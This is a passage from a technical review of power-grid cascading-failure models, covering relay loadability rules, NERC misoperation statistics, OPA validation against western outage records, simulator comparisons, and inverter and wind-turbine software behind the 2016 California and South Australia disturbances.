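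The result depends on the rating. With the lower rating that FirstEnergy's neighbours used, about 1,800 amperes, a compliant relay could have had a threshold of almost 63 ohms, nearly the same as the impedance at which the line tripped. The rule also sets its limit at only one voltage. At 80% of normal voltage, which East Lima–Fostoria Central reached in 2003, a relay set exactly at the limit would trip at 141% of the line's rating.

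Within those limits, the rule removes a known bad response, and engineers can apply it by comparing a setting with a rating, without estimating how often the line will be overloaded. The rule also addresses the common failure mode the Task Force identified, because it changes the setting policy that many relays shared. Lowering p in the Cornell model represents neither the removal of that response nor the change in the shared policy.

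Modellers can also check their trip assumptions against the rule. At normal voltage and the same 30-degree angle, a compliant relay set exactly at the rule's limit trips at 176% of the line's rating. The Cornell model's misoperation curve makes a trip certain at 140%, and OPA can take out any line that redispatch leaves at its flow limit. Neither assumption describes a relay that meets the first criterion, although an overloaded line can still sag into a tree and trip.

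Owners may still interpret the criteria differently. NERC (2026) had drafted guidance to help them apply the criteria more consistently and accurately, and the guidance was awaiting approval in July 2026. The rule does not cover the protection inside solar and battery inverters.

### What misoperation records count

Another NERC standard, PRC-004, requires owners to find out whether their relays misoperated and to correct the cause. NERC collects the counts in a database called MIDAS. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from the regional reliability body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, explains the usual measure:

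misoperation rate = misoperations / total protection system operations

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations during 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The table shows how the rate changed from 2023 across North America and in two of NERC's six regions. The percentages are calculated from NERC's counts.

| Area | Misoperations / operations, 2023 | Rate | Misoperations / operations, 2024 | Rate |
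|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,118 / 17,871 | 6.3% | 1,085 / 19,370 | 5.6% |
| Northeast | 145 / 1,752 | 8.3% | 191 / 1,559 | 12.3% |
| West | 196 / 4,138 | 4.7% | 213 / 4,698 | 4.5% |

Relays in the West misoperated more times in 2024 than in 2023, but the misoperation rate fell because the total number of operations rose faster. Growth in operations also accounts for about 70% of the fall in the rate across North America. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the North American rate would have fallen only to 6.1%.

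The Northeast shows the opposite effect. Misoperations there increased, which NERC partly attributes to flooding and to repeat misoperations on equipment that owners had not yet repaired. But operations also fell, probably because of milder conditions, better tree trimming or new equipment. These changes are good for the grid, but they raised the misoperation rate by reducing the total number of operations.

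Incorrect settings caused 26% of the misoperations in 2024. Technicians leaving equipment in the wrong state caused 9%, and design errors and logic errors each caused 4%. NERC classes these four causes, which total 43%, as human error. Failed or malfunctioning relays were the other leading cause. WECC, the reliability body for the West, attributed 41% of incidents there to incorrect settings and 14% to relay failures.

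NERC's cause codes do not distinguish relay settings that were mistakes from those that were reasonable when chosen but became wrong as conditions changed. A modeller therefore cannot tell from the codes whether to treat a relay with an incorrect setting as defective or sound.

More recent regional figures suggest little change. WECC reported 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations for the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen gave a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest in 2024 and projected a similar rate for 2025. NERC released its next annual assessment, covering 2025, on 24 June 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

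NERC also counts disturbances that involved misoperations, which made up 34 (57%) of the 60 transmission-related events that met its reporting criteria in 2024. This figure is more informative than Phadke and Thorp's 75%, which included disturbances where relays may have worked correctly. But a large event involves many relay operations, any of which could be a misoperation. If each operation independently had a 5.6% chance of being a misoperation, an event with 15 operations would include at least one 58% of the time. The share of events with misoperations therefore does not by itself show that misoperations made those events larger.

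### From operations to exposures

NERC's rate and the probability of a hidden failure in a simulation have different denominators, so the first can't simply be used as the second. NERC divides by the number of times that relays operated, while the Cornell model's p is a probability per exposure. Most exposures leave no record, because a sound relay does nothing.

Suppose that lightning strikes 1,000 lines in a year and the relays on those lines clear every fault. For simplicity, count each cleared fault as one operation. Each fault exposes six nearby relays, and each exposed relay has a 1% chance of tripping wrongly. The 6,000 exposures then produce 60 misoperations, and the misoperation rate is

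60 / (1,000 + 60) = 5.7%

A probability of 1% per exposure therefore gives almost the same rate as the one NERC reported for 2024. More generally, if each correct operation exposes k relays,

misoperation rate = kp / (1 + kp)

For a rate of 5.6%, p is about 3% if k is 2, 1% if k is 6, and 0.3% if k is 20. NERC publishes no figure for k, the number of relays exposed. It does give each misoperation an impact score, but bases it on voltage class, equipment type, cause and category.

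Barnes and colleagues illustrate how easy it is to confuse the two quantities. They treat hidden failures and misoperations as mostly the same thing, and they cite an older estimate that misoperations make up 10% of relay operations. If a modeller used 10% as p in this example, the 1,000 faults would cause 600 false trips, and more than a third of all operations would be misoperations.

In the Northeast, about half of misoperations happen without a fault. Suppose this is true of 30 of the 60 misoperations in the example, so that p is only 0.5%. If better tree trimming then halves the number of faults, the relays make 500 correct operations, 15 misoperations after faults and 30 without a fault. The misoperation rate rises from 5.7% to 8.3%, even though p has not changed and the grid has 15 fewer misoperations.

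The records still help to judge the Cornell model's value of p, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.01 to 0.02, or 1% to 2%. That is within the 0.3% to 3% range calculated above, while the 25% derived by assuming one opportunity per hour and five failures is far outside it. This is better support than the agreement between Chen's two estimates, because it comes from counts of real relay operations. But it applies mainly to ordinary faults on a healthy grid, and the low voltages and heavy flows of a cascade may expose defects that an ordinary fault does not.

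A simulation that draws a new random number at every exposure also misses the pattern of repeat misoperations seen in the Northeast. A defect remains in a relay until somebody repairs it, so the relay may trip wrongly each time the same condition recurs. If 1% of relays are defective, the average chance of a false trip may be 1%, but it will be close to 100% for some relays and zero for the rest.

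### Adding relays to the models

*Criticality in a cascading failure blackout model* (Nedic, Dobson and colleagues, 2006) used the Manchester model, which calculates voltages but still trips neighbouring lines at random. Power engineers call these unwanted trips sympathetic tripping. The average blackout size grew sharply above a critical loading, much as in simpler models. The Manchester model also differs from OPA in how it treats voltage and generators, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of sympathetic tripping.

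Mei and colleagues made a smaller change in *An Improved OPA Model and Blackout Risk Assessment* (2009), which added relay misoperation to OPA. This lets a line within its limit trip during a cascade, which p1 does not allow. The model therefore treats defective relays separately from overloads, but the modeller still has to supply a probability of misoperation.

Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, instead simulated what each relay measures and when it trips. A sound relay trips when the quantity it measures, such as current, voltage or impedance, enters the range set by its design. A hidden failure enlarges that range, so the relay can also trip at some values outside the original one.

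For example, if a relay should trip only on a large current in one direction and its directional contact sticks shut, H also includes large currents in the other direction.

This definition separates the two kinds of harmful trip. If W enters R without a fault, a working relay trips in conditions its designers did not foresee, as happened on Sammis–Star. If W enters the part of H outside R, only a defective relay trips. The Cornell model and OPA cannot make this distinction because they have no measured quantity to base it on.

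A run of the simulation works as follows:

1. Choose at random which relays have hidden failures.
2. Apply a short circuit at one or more substations.
3. Calculate the voltages and flows with the full alternating-current equations, and the response of the generators with differential equations.
4. Trip every line, transformer or generator whose relay measures a value within its tripping range.
5. Move forward by a small time step and return to step 3.

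The run ends early if the generators lose synchronism, which Meyur defines as one group's rotors being more than 180 degrees ahead of another's. Only step 1 is random, so a defective relay stays defective throughout a run, as a real one would until somebody repaired it.

The simulation showed that flow can be a poor guide to tripping. Meyur compared three disturbances that all increased the flow on the same 500-kilovolt line. In two of them, the line tripped about a second and a half after the initial fault because the voltage had collapsed, which brought the impedance into the relay's zones. The line stayed in service in the third, which had the highest flow, although a rule based on flow would have tripped it.

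Another result seems to contradict Bae and Thorp's proof about misoperations. When Meyur raised the probability of a hidden failure in line relays from 0.2% to 65%, some cascades became smaller. The extra false trips cut off a lot of load at the start, which helped the remaining generators match demand and stay synchronised. Bae and Thorp's simulation did not represent generator dynamics, so early load loss could not have this benefit in it. Meyur called the 65% figure extremely pessimistic, so the result is good evidence that a false trip can limit a cascade but gives little indication of how often this happens with realistic relays.

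Meyur ran each case 20 times. By Bae and Thorp's formula, estimating a 1% probability to within 20% takes about 10,000 runs, so 20 runs can demonstrate a mechanism but are too few to measure the risk of a rare cascade. Importance sampling could reduce the number needed, but each run would still require a calculation for every time step.

### What the detail costs

More detailed models do not always give very different results. Barnes and colleagues cite a study by Fitzmaurice and colleagues that compared simulations with generator dynamics to simpler ones that calculate a series of steady states. The two types produced highly correlated sequences of line failures. If that holds generally, modellers can learn much of the likely order of outages without simulating generator dynamics.

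Meyur reached a less favourable conclusion about steady-state models. The DC model underestimated the number of substations that lost service and could not detect the loss of synchronism. But the DC model also used a different tripping rule, removing a line only when the phase angle across it exceeded 70 degrees. At that angle the DC approximation overstates the flow by about 30%, because it replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the DC power flow from the effect of leaving out relays. Meyur also compared the DC model with another simulation, not with a recorded blackout.

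The detailed approach needs data that modellers rarely have. According to Barnes and colleagues, a cascade simulation may need relay settings, the probabilities of breaker and bus failures, and a map of the breakers inside each substation, as well as the usual data on loads, lines and generators. Ordinary power-flow models treat a substation as a single point, so they cannot show that one slow breaker will disconnect five lines, as happened at West Akron in 2003. Relay trips also change the equations suddenly, and a program may then fail to find a solution, so commercial programs that simulate generator dynamics often leave relays out.

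The amount of settings data alone is large. NERC counted 30,014 transmission circuits above 100 kilovolts in North America in 2024. A distance relay with three zones has three reaches and two deliberate delays, so one such relay at each end of every circuit would require about 300,000 settings. That total excludes duplicate relays, ground-fault protection, and the protection of generators and transformers.

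Even a complete file of intended settings would leave out many of the dangerous cases. If an engineer specifies 55 ohms and a technician enters 88, a simulation based on the file will use 55 while the relay uses 88. People normally correct such errors once they find them, so a modeller still needs a probability for the errors that nobody has found. The file is most useful for finding relays that work as intended but will still act harmfully.

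Defects may not occur independently from one relay to the next. Barnes and colleagues report that utilities increasingly use identical relays for backup, partly because using several manufacturers' products makes incorrect settings more likely. Even relays from different manufacturers tend to contain parts from the same suppliers. Choosing defective relays separately at the start of a run preserves each defect over time but misses these shared causes.

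Better records may help in estimating the probabilities. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Highlights and Trends* (2025) describes a NERC working group's plans for an annual misoperation report, which include making the data complete and requesting more information from owners. In July 2026 NERC described the report as a detailed study of events for protection engineers, with no emphasis on rates. Engineers could learn from such a study what exposed a defect, but to estimate p they would also need the number of relays that were exposed and did not trip.

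The loadability rule can replace some of the missing settings for sound relays. A modeller who knows a line's voltage and rating can calculate the largest threshold that the first criterion allows at 30 degrees, and assume the relay is set there. This gives a cautious estimate of when a compliant relay could trip on load, and it uses data that most grid models already contain. The estimate needs a model that calculates voltage, and it fails if the owner used one of the other 12 criteria, had the wrong rating or made a mistake in the setting.

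## Testing OPA against western North American outage records

A modeller who lacks relay settings can still estimate a trip probability from recorded outages, as OPA's developers did for the western interconnection, the grid that covers western North America. Morgan, Dobson and colleagues ran OPA on a 1,553-bus model of that grid for a California Energy Commission project on extreme blackout risk, described in *Extreme Events Phase 2* (2011). *Validating OPA with WECC data* (2013) also used a 1,553-bus model. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues extended the test to models with 2,504 and 19,402 buses in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019).

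### The outage records

Carreras and colleagues took the sizes of past blackouts from NERC's records. They also used 8,864 line outages that the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the Pacific Northwest, had recorded over ten years and made public. They had no comparable data from other western utilities, so they assumed that Bonneville's outages were typical of the whole West.

They compared OPA with these records on the load lost in each blackout, the number of lines lost in each blackout, and the propagation λ, which is the average number of further outages that each outage causes. (This λ has nothing to do with the growth factor for demand in the first OPA paper.)

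Simulated demand grows by about 2% a year for centuries, so a blackout of 300 megawatts would be large at the start of a run and trivial at the end. Carreras and colleagues therefore measured load lost as a fraction of demand. They counted a cascade as a blackout if it cut off at least 0.01% of demand, and counted a single local failure as one if it cut off at least 0.04%. On a grid with 100,000 megawatts of demand, these thresholds are 10 and 40 megawatts. US utilities have to report load losses of at least 100 or 300 megawatts, depending on the circumstances, so the simulated blackouts include many that would be too small to appear in the records.

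### Counting propagation

To calculate λ, an analyst first uses the times of the outages to sort them into cascades, and then sorts each cascade into generations. Suppose that a gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade, and that outages less than a minute apart belong to the same generation. Four invented cascades might then look like this:

| Cascade | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
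|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every outage counts as a parent, even if nothing followed it, and every outage after the first generation counts as a child. There are nine parents and four children, so

λ = 4 / 9 ≈ 0.44

The analyst can also calculate λ separately for each generation. Here the five outages of the first generation have two children, a ratio of 0.4, and the two outages of the second generation have two children, a ratio of 1. In Bonneville's records λ also rises as a cascade continues, then levels off. A model with a constant λ would therefore underestimate how often a cascade that has already taken out several lines goes on to take out many more.

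The method uses only the times of the outages, not their causes. If lightning strikes one line at 14:00 and another at 14:20, the second outage counts as a child of the first. OPA models causes but not elapsed time, so one generation, which is a round of redispatch and line outages, could represent two seconds or half an hour. Even when the values of λ match, therefore, they measure somewhat different quantities.

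### Three models of the same grid

Carreras and colleagues adjusted OPA's parameters on the 1,553-bus network, where they could simulate 200,000 days, or nearly 550 years. They found several sets of parameters that matched the western data reasonably well, and described one typical set. To transfer it to a larger network, they kept two products constant:

p0 × NL = 0.106 and p1 × NL = 63

where NL is the number of lines. They had found earlier that this rule gave consistent results on artificial networks. It also worked for the 2,504-bus network. Both of these networks matched the records closely on load lost and lines lost, and satisfactorily on λ, which Carreras and colleagues compared over the first 20 generations.

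The 19,402-bus network used the same rule and failed badly on both load lost and lines lost. Carreras and colleagues suspected that the cause was its large share of tree-like lines. A tree-like line is the only connection to everything beyond it, like the last line to a remote town, whereas power can reach each bus in the meshed part of a grid by several paths. More detailed models include more tree-like lines, which made up 11% of the lines in the smallest network, 19% in the middle one and 56% in the largest.

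To check this explanation, they simplified the largest network in stages. They first replaced each tree with a single bus that had the tree's total load and generation, which left 8,590 buses. Further simplification produced networks of 7,427 and 4,866 buses. All three matched the records under the original rule, which is good evidence that the trees had caused the failure.

The next step was to make OPA work on the full network. Changing p0 on the tree-like lines made little difference, but dividing p1 by ten on those lines brought the simulation into very good agreement with the records. The calculation took 50 days of computer time.

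### What the fitted p1 measures

The table shows the values of p1 that follow from 63 / NL, next to the value from the first OPA paper.

| Network | Number of lines | p1 |
|---|---|---|
| 73 buses (2001) | 108 | 0.3 |
| 1,553 buses | 2,114 | 0.030 |
| 2,504 buses | 3,345 | 0.019 |
| 19,402 buses, meshed lines | 22,113 in total | 0.0028 |
| 19,402 buses, tree-like lines | (included above) | 0.00028 |

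When a major meshed line that appears in all three western networks is overloaded, its chance of going out (p1) is 3% in the smallest network, 1.9% in the middle one and 0.28% in the largest. The line's relays, its wires and the trees beneath it are the same in each case. The only difference is how many other lines the modeller chose to include, so p1 cannot be the failure rate of a relay, or of anything else on that line.

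Most of the hundredfold fall since 2001 also comes from the number of lines. For a grid with 108 lines, the rule gives a p1 of 0.58, the same order of magnitude as the 0.3 that Dobson and colleagues assumed. The rule cannot hold for grids with fewer than 63 lines, because it gives them a probability above 1.

The rule plausibly works as well as it does because the outage records constrain the product of p1 and the number of lines at their limits. If redispatch leaves 1% of the lines at their limits, that is about 21 lines in the smallest network, 33 in the middle one and 221 in the largest. Multiplying each number by that network's p1 gives an average of 0.63 further outages in every case. A modeller who includes more lines has to give each one a smaller probability. NERC's misoperation rate has the same ambiguity, because it depends on the probability of a false trip multiplied by the number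 of exposed relays.

Carreras and colleagues wrote that the real counterpart of p1 combines several factors and is hard to determine from grid data, so they adjusted p1 within a physically reasonable range until the model's output fitted the outage records. They called p1 "a poorly determined physical parameter", though not an arbitrary one.

They cut p1 tenfold on tree-like lines to balance upgrades across the network. When a tree-like line goes out, everything beyond it loses power, so OPA always records a blackout and strengthens the line. An outage in the meshed part causes a blackout less often. The lower p1 offsets this difference by making overloaded tree-like lines go out less often, but it is not evidence that their relays are ten times less likely to trip on overload.

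Reading p0 as an outage rate is also a mistake. With p0 × NL at 0.106, the simulated West has a random initial outage about once every nine days, while Bonneville alone averaged 2.4 recorded outages a day. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of Bonneville's outages followed from others and most led to no blackout. But two of the comparisons describe a typical blackout and the third describes what follows an outage, so a large error in how often lines fail could go unnoticed.

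### Fitting, prediction and change

There are three increasingly difficult ways to test a model against records. The first checks whether it reproduces the data its builders used to set the parameters, the second whether it predicts data they held back, and the third whether it predicts what will happen after somebody changes the grid.

OPA has passed the easiest of these tests. It reproduces three statistics at once, which is harder than matching a tail exponent alone. It also does not match the western data automatically, since the result depends on the parameters, as the failure of the 19,402-bus network showed.

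The evidence that OPA can predict held-back data is weak. The 2,504-bus network matched without a new fit, but Carreras and colleagues compared it with the same blackouts and line outages that they had used for the smaller network. The match therefore supports the scaling rule for networks of similar shape but does not test OPA on new events. The rule's more difficult prediction, for the 19,402-bus network, failed until they adjusted p1 to fit the data. They also reasoned that a model with the right number of lines lost per blackout should have the right λ, and checked this, but both statistics come from the same 8,864 outages.

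A proper test would be fairly easy to design. A modeller could fit OPA to the first five years of Bonneville's records and predict λ for the next five, or fit it to Bonneville and predict the outages of another western utility. The 2019 study reported no test of either kind and did not replay any individual blackout, such as the one in 2003.

No published comparison shows that OPA can correctly predict the effect of a change to the grid, and its fit to the outage records can't show this either, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that on two grids every outage puts four more lines at risk, each with a 10% chance of tripping. Defective relays cause the trips on the first grid, while sound relays responding to overload cause them on the second. Both grids have a λ of 0.4, and a cascade that starts with one outage takes out an average of 1 / (1 − λ), or about 1.67 lines. The number of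 lines lost per cascade has the same distribution on both grids.

Now both utilities repair half of their defective relays. On the first grid, λ falls to 0.2 and the average cascade to 1.25 lines, while on the second nothing changes. The utilities could not have worked out which result to expect from outage times recorded before the repairs, however many they had. They would have needed to know why each line tripped.

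The relay loadability rule of 2010 could provide a real test of OPA. A modeller could fit OPA to outages from before the rule, lower p1 to represent compliant relays, and compare the predicted λ with later records. But there is no way to translate a new relay setting into a new p1, so the modeller would not know how far to lower it. The modeller would also have to separate the rule's effect from those of other practices that changed over the same period, including tree trimming.

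Researchers nevertheless widely use OPA and its variants to generate cascades or to "validate mitigation strategies", according to *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025). That study used an improved OPA to generate 130,000 cascades on a model of the northeastern grid, by which point its main results had nearly stopped changing. Generating more cascades makes the results more precise but, as with importance sampling, cannot correct a wrong assumption about why lines trip.

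Utilities have some of the data that could narrow down the mechanism. US transmission owners report a cause for each major line outage to NERC, using codes such as lightning, equipment failure, human error and the condition of the power system. In OPA, lines go out after the first generation only if they are at their limits. If the recorded causes and flows showed that many later outages were on lines below their limits, OPA would be wrong about the mechanism even if it matched λ.

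### The case for long-run statistics

Carreras and colleagues wanted to calculate the risk of blackouts over decades, not to identify why individual lines trip. The distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail, so large, infrequent cascades carry more of that risk than small ones. Nobody can observe enough large cascades on one grid in a few years, and engineers keep changing the grid in response to those that happen. OPA includes this response, and its developers believe this may well be why it reproduces the western statistics.

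A working group on cascading failure at the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, broadly supports this choice of target in *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and others. The group considered it usually too strict to require a simulation to reproduce a real sequence of outages, because a small difference in flow can decide whether a line trips, and that trip can redirect the whole cascade. Even the real grid may respond differently to similar events on successive days. The group recommended comparing the quantities that correspond to the conclusions an engineer wants to draw.

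By that standard, the western validation is good support for using OPA to estimate how often blackouts of a given size will occur, as long as people keep operating and upgrading the grid much as they have. It is much weaker support for conclusions about relays. Carreras and colleagues say their calculations do not address the short-term risk on a grid that stays as it is.

The proposed explanation for OPA's success is also uncertain. A fixed grid can produce a similar tail near its critical loading, as the Cornell model did, so OPA's match with the outage records does not show that the cycle of blackouts and upgrades is needed to produce the tail. Running OPA on the western network with the upgrades switched off would test this more directly.

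Bialek and colleagues regarded a good statistical match as a positive sign, but warned that it does not prove a simulation valid. A poor match is more conclusive. For example, a model that cannot produce the heavy tail in the records cannot be valid for long cascades.

*Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) illustrates why this is so with a theoretical result. It describes a general model in which lines fail at random, with probabilities that the modeller can choose, and finds the same kind of power-law tail as earlier models that removed every line above its capacity. Whether overloaded lines trip by chance or with certainty does not affect the tail in these models, although it matters a great deal to someone choosing relay settings.

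### Comparing simulators with each other

Because records of large cascades are scarce, researchers also compare simulators with one another. These comparisons can reveal which results depend on a modeller's choices, but they cannot show that any simulator is right.

TRELSS, the other simulator in the California project, treats protection differently from OPA. It approximates relays by removing a predetermined group of equipment whenever a fault occurs within that group. It can therefore represent one fault disconnecting several lines, which OPA cannot do because it draws separately for each line, but someone has to specify the groups in advance. Researchers ran TRELSS on a western model of about 16,000 buses with about 33,000 initiating events.

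Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues ran several widely used tools on the same test grid for *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (2018). All were quasi-steady-state simulators, which calculate a series of settled flows and leave out the swings between them. The tools' results showed common trends but differed on expected losses, the number of lines lost and which lines were critical. The researchers concluded that an engineer's choice of tool could affect the recommendations.

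Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, plotted the 2018 results alongside new simulations and historical data. Some tools simulated far more line outages than others, and he questioned whether a simulation is still meaningful after it has tripped 100 of the grid's 120 lines.

Cotilla-Sanchez compared two simulators that share much of their code. One uses the DC power flow, and the other calculates the motion of the generators and includes relays that respond to voltage, frequency and impedance. He matched their overload relays as closely as he could. Both then simulated all 7,140 ways of losing two lines and an equal number of randomly chosen ways of losing three. To measure how well the cascades agreed, he used

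R = average of (lines that trip in both simulators / lines that trip in either)

leaving out the initial outages. If one simulator trips lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other trips lines 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two lines out of five, and R is 0.4.

| Initial outages | Cascades compared | R |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 26 | 0.56 |
| Three lines | 77 | 0.17 |
| All | 103 | 0.27 |

The two simulators produced very similar distributions of the number of lines lost, especially for medium-sized cascades, but they mostly tripped different lines. In the average cascade, only about a quarter of the lines that tripped in either simulator tripped in both. The simulators' distributions of load lost were similar for small blackouts but diverged for larger ones.

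This result is less encouraging than the earlier comparison by Fitzmaurice and colleagues, which introduced the same measure and found substantial agreement. The agreement may depend on how severe the initial outages are, since R fell by more than two-thirds when the cascade began with three lost lines instead of two.

The simulators agreed much better on which lines were involved most often. Every line that ranked in the top five for starting cascades in the DC simulator also did so in the dynamic one, and the lists for later outages were about 80% the same. Cotilla-Sanchez inferred that strengthening these lines would probably reduce risk whichever simulator is right. That seems reasonable for this grid, but the two programs share code and have similar overload rules, so they could have the same error.

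He also describes a comparison by Dai and colleagues, who ran a quasi-steady-state and a dynamic simulator and found that scheduling generators to satisfy several security constraints can increase the risk of cascades by overloading critical lines. Earlier work with the DC simulator had found that risk can be higher at lower demand. Both results complicate the pattern found with OPA and the Cornell model, in which risk grows with loading and rises steeply past a critical point.

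Faster models tend to be more reliable at the start of a cascade. Bialek and colleagues describe a test on the Italian grid in which a simplified simulator matched a detailed dynamic one well in the early stages, when overloads were the main cause, but poorly later. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that predicts when protection will disconnect power plants. In 185 simulated events, 55 of them dangerous, the method always identified the first plant to trip after the initial event, with a timing error of at most 45 milliseconds. Across the first layers of all the cascades, it predicted 124 trips correctly and six incorrectly. It predicted too many trips in later layers, partly because it adds up the effects of successive trips without allowing for the time between them.

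Newer models do not necessarily have better evidence for their trip probabilities. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) makes a line's chance of going out rise smoothly with its loading, and uses 0.05 for the parameter that controls how sharply it rises. The validation it describes uses simulations on a 39-bus test grid. These can show how the method behaves and which initial outages it ranks as most dangerous, but checking that value would require records of how often real lines trip at each level of loading.

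## Disturbances involving control software missing from grid models, 2016–2026

OPA and the simulators compared with it mainly model transmission lines, but much of the equipment that now disconnects during a disturbance is at the ends of those lines. Solar panels and many wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current under the control of software. Similar software controls when data centres switch from the grid to backup power. These programs follow written rules that often only the manufacturer can read, so they are more opaque than relays but less opaque than learned controllers.

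From 2016, investigators traced several large disturbances to rules in this software that grid operators' simulations had left out.

### Solar inverters in California, August 2016

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire reached a group of high-voltage lines in Southern California and caused 15 faults. Relays cleared all of them normally. But after a fault at 11:45 a.m. that lasted about 42 milliseconds, solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, although the fault had not disconnected any of them. A task force investigated, and NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) gives its findings.

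About 700 megawatts came from inverters that had calculated a grid frequency below 57 hertz and tripped. The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. An inverter calculates frequency from how quickly the phase angle of the voltage changes:

f = 60 + Δθ / (360 × T)

Here Δθ is the unexpected change in the angle, in degrees, over a period of T seconds. A fault can make the angle jump. If it jumps backward by 18 degrees within one cycle (a sixtieth of a second), the formula gives 57 hertz, even though the generators are still turning at almost their normal speed.

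The inverters tripped if the low reading lasted 10 milliseconds. Manufacturers had chosen such a short delay because a table in a NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or lower. They thought the table required inverters to trip, and the task force recommended clarifying that it only permitted tripping.

Momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is more than 10% above or below normal, accounted for about another 450 megawatts of lost output. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying a further 100 megawatts tripped because of high current on the solar panels' side, and in June 2017 the manufacturers still did not know why.

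Of these, the false frequency reading is the closest to a hidden failure. The calculation was wrong, nobody noticed until a nearby fault exposed the error, and the jump in angle that caused the false reading weakens with distance from the fault. But a stuck timer affects one relay, while this flaw was in the design of a model of inverter, so every unit with the same settings had it. Momentary cessation was a deliberate design choice by manufacturers, not a defect, and some connection agreements expressly allowed it, but its combined effect on the grid came as a surprise.

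Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator then found that inverters had disconnected after eleven faults between that day and May 2017. The disconnections during the fire involved 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers, so nobody could have found the whole problem by studying one plant.

For its simulations, the task force replaced the existing solar models with a generic one that included momentary cessation. In the simulated 11:45 fault, about 4,013 megawatts of solar power stopped, roughly nine times the recorded loss of 450 megawatts. The engineers intended this as a worst case, so they assumed the same voltage threshold at every plant and unusually high solar output. The real measurements, taken about every four seconds, may also have missed brief interruptions.

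The simulation left out the false frequency reading that had caused most of the real loss. The engineers could not model it and assumed that new settings would solve the problem. Such programs represent voltage as a clean wave with a size and an angle, so they do not include the distorted waveform that caused the error. Manufacturers found the error by playing recordings of the fault into real inverters. One of the inverters calculated a frequency very close to its 57-hertz trip setting.

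The manufacturer of that model agreed to delay tripping by five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency, far longer than a normal fault lasts. Momentary cessation was harder to remove. At least one manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or possibly replacement. The task force therefore recommended that inverters that could not avoid momentary cessation should restore their output within five seconds. NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) describes how solar plants in Southern California cut their output again after line faults in those months.

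### Wind turbines in South Australia, September 2016

Six weeks after the Blue Cut fire, two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. The resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes, while wind farms were supplying almost half of the state's 1,826 megawatts of demand.

The turbines rode through each dip, staying connected and then resuming normal output. But software in most of them counted the dips and disconnected or stopped the turbine once the count exceeded a preset limit. The limit protects the turbine from mechanical stress and gives the resistors that absorb surplus energy time to cool. The output of nine wind farms fell by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds.

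The table groups the wind farms by their limits. Its data come from *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the state's grid. The losses for each group are calculated from the report's figures for individual farms.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed at the time | Sustained loss (megawatts) | Dips allowed afterwards |
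|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, The Bluff, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap | 2 in 2 minutes | 198 | 6, or 15 to 19, in 2 minutes |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 in 30 minutes | 194 | 20 in 120 minutes |
| Mt Millar | No fixed number | 65 | Owner was considering a different change |
| Canunda, Waterloo, Lake Bonney 2 and 3 | 10 in 30 minutes | None | No change |

Most of the turbines in the first row stopped at the third dip they registered, and those in the second row stopped together at the sixth. Mt Millar had no counter, but its turbines cut their output to zero at each dip and recovered slowly. High winds, rather than the dips, caused about 35 megawatts of the total loss.

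Power from the neighbouring state of Victoria replaced the lost generation until the flow on the Heywood Interconnector, the main link between the two states, became too high. Protection then tripped the link, about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm's output fell. Frequency dropped too fast for automatic load shedding to work, and 850,000 customers lost power.

AEMO had not known about the counters, which were missing from the models that the affected wind farms' owners had submitted for its simulations. When AEMO simulated the storm without the sustained loss of wind power, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even if high winds removed another 200 megawatts. Its models would therefore have predicted that the state would avoid a blackout.

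Nobody had reported this setting to the operator. AGL, a wind farm owner, said that its farms had performed as designed and in line with the performance standards. AEMO confirmed that the standards contained no minimum requirement that would have prevented the sustained loss. Owners said they could raise the preset numbers somewhat without harming the turbines, so the numbers were not hard physical limits. The investigators found one true defect, a set of current sensors connected backwards at one wind farm, but it affected only how equipment there regulated voltage.

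From 3 October, AEMO planned for the loss of several wind farms as a single event, and restricted their output until the owners had raised the limits. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds, and all the operating wind farms in the table's first row stayed connected. AEMO judged that some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected under the old limits.

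The raised limits could still be exceeded. The transmission company's records included as many as 11 faults within 30 minutes, one more than the farms in the last row could tolerate, though AEMO thought it unlikely that every fault would cause a deep enough voltage dip at each farm to count. AEMO also could not establish the limits at three other farms, because two of the operators had not replied and the third said it could not provide the information.

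### Data centres in Virginia, 2024–2026

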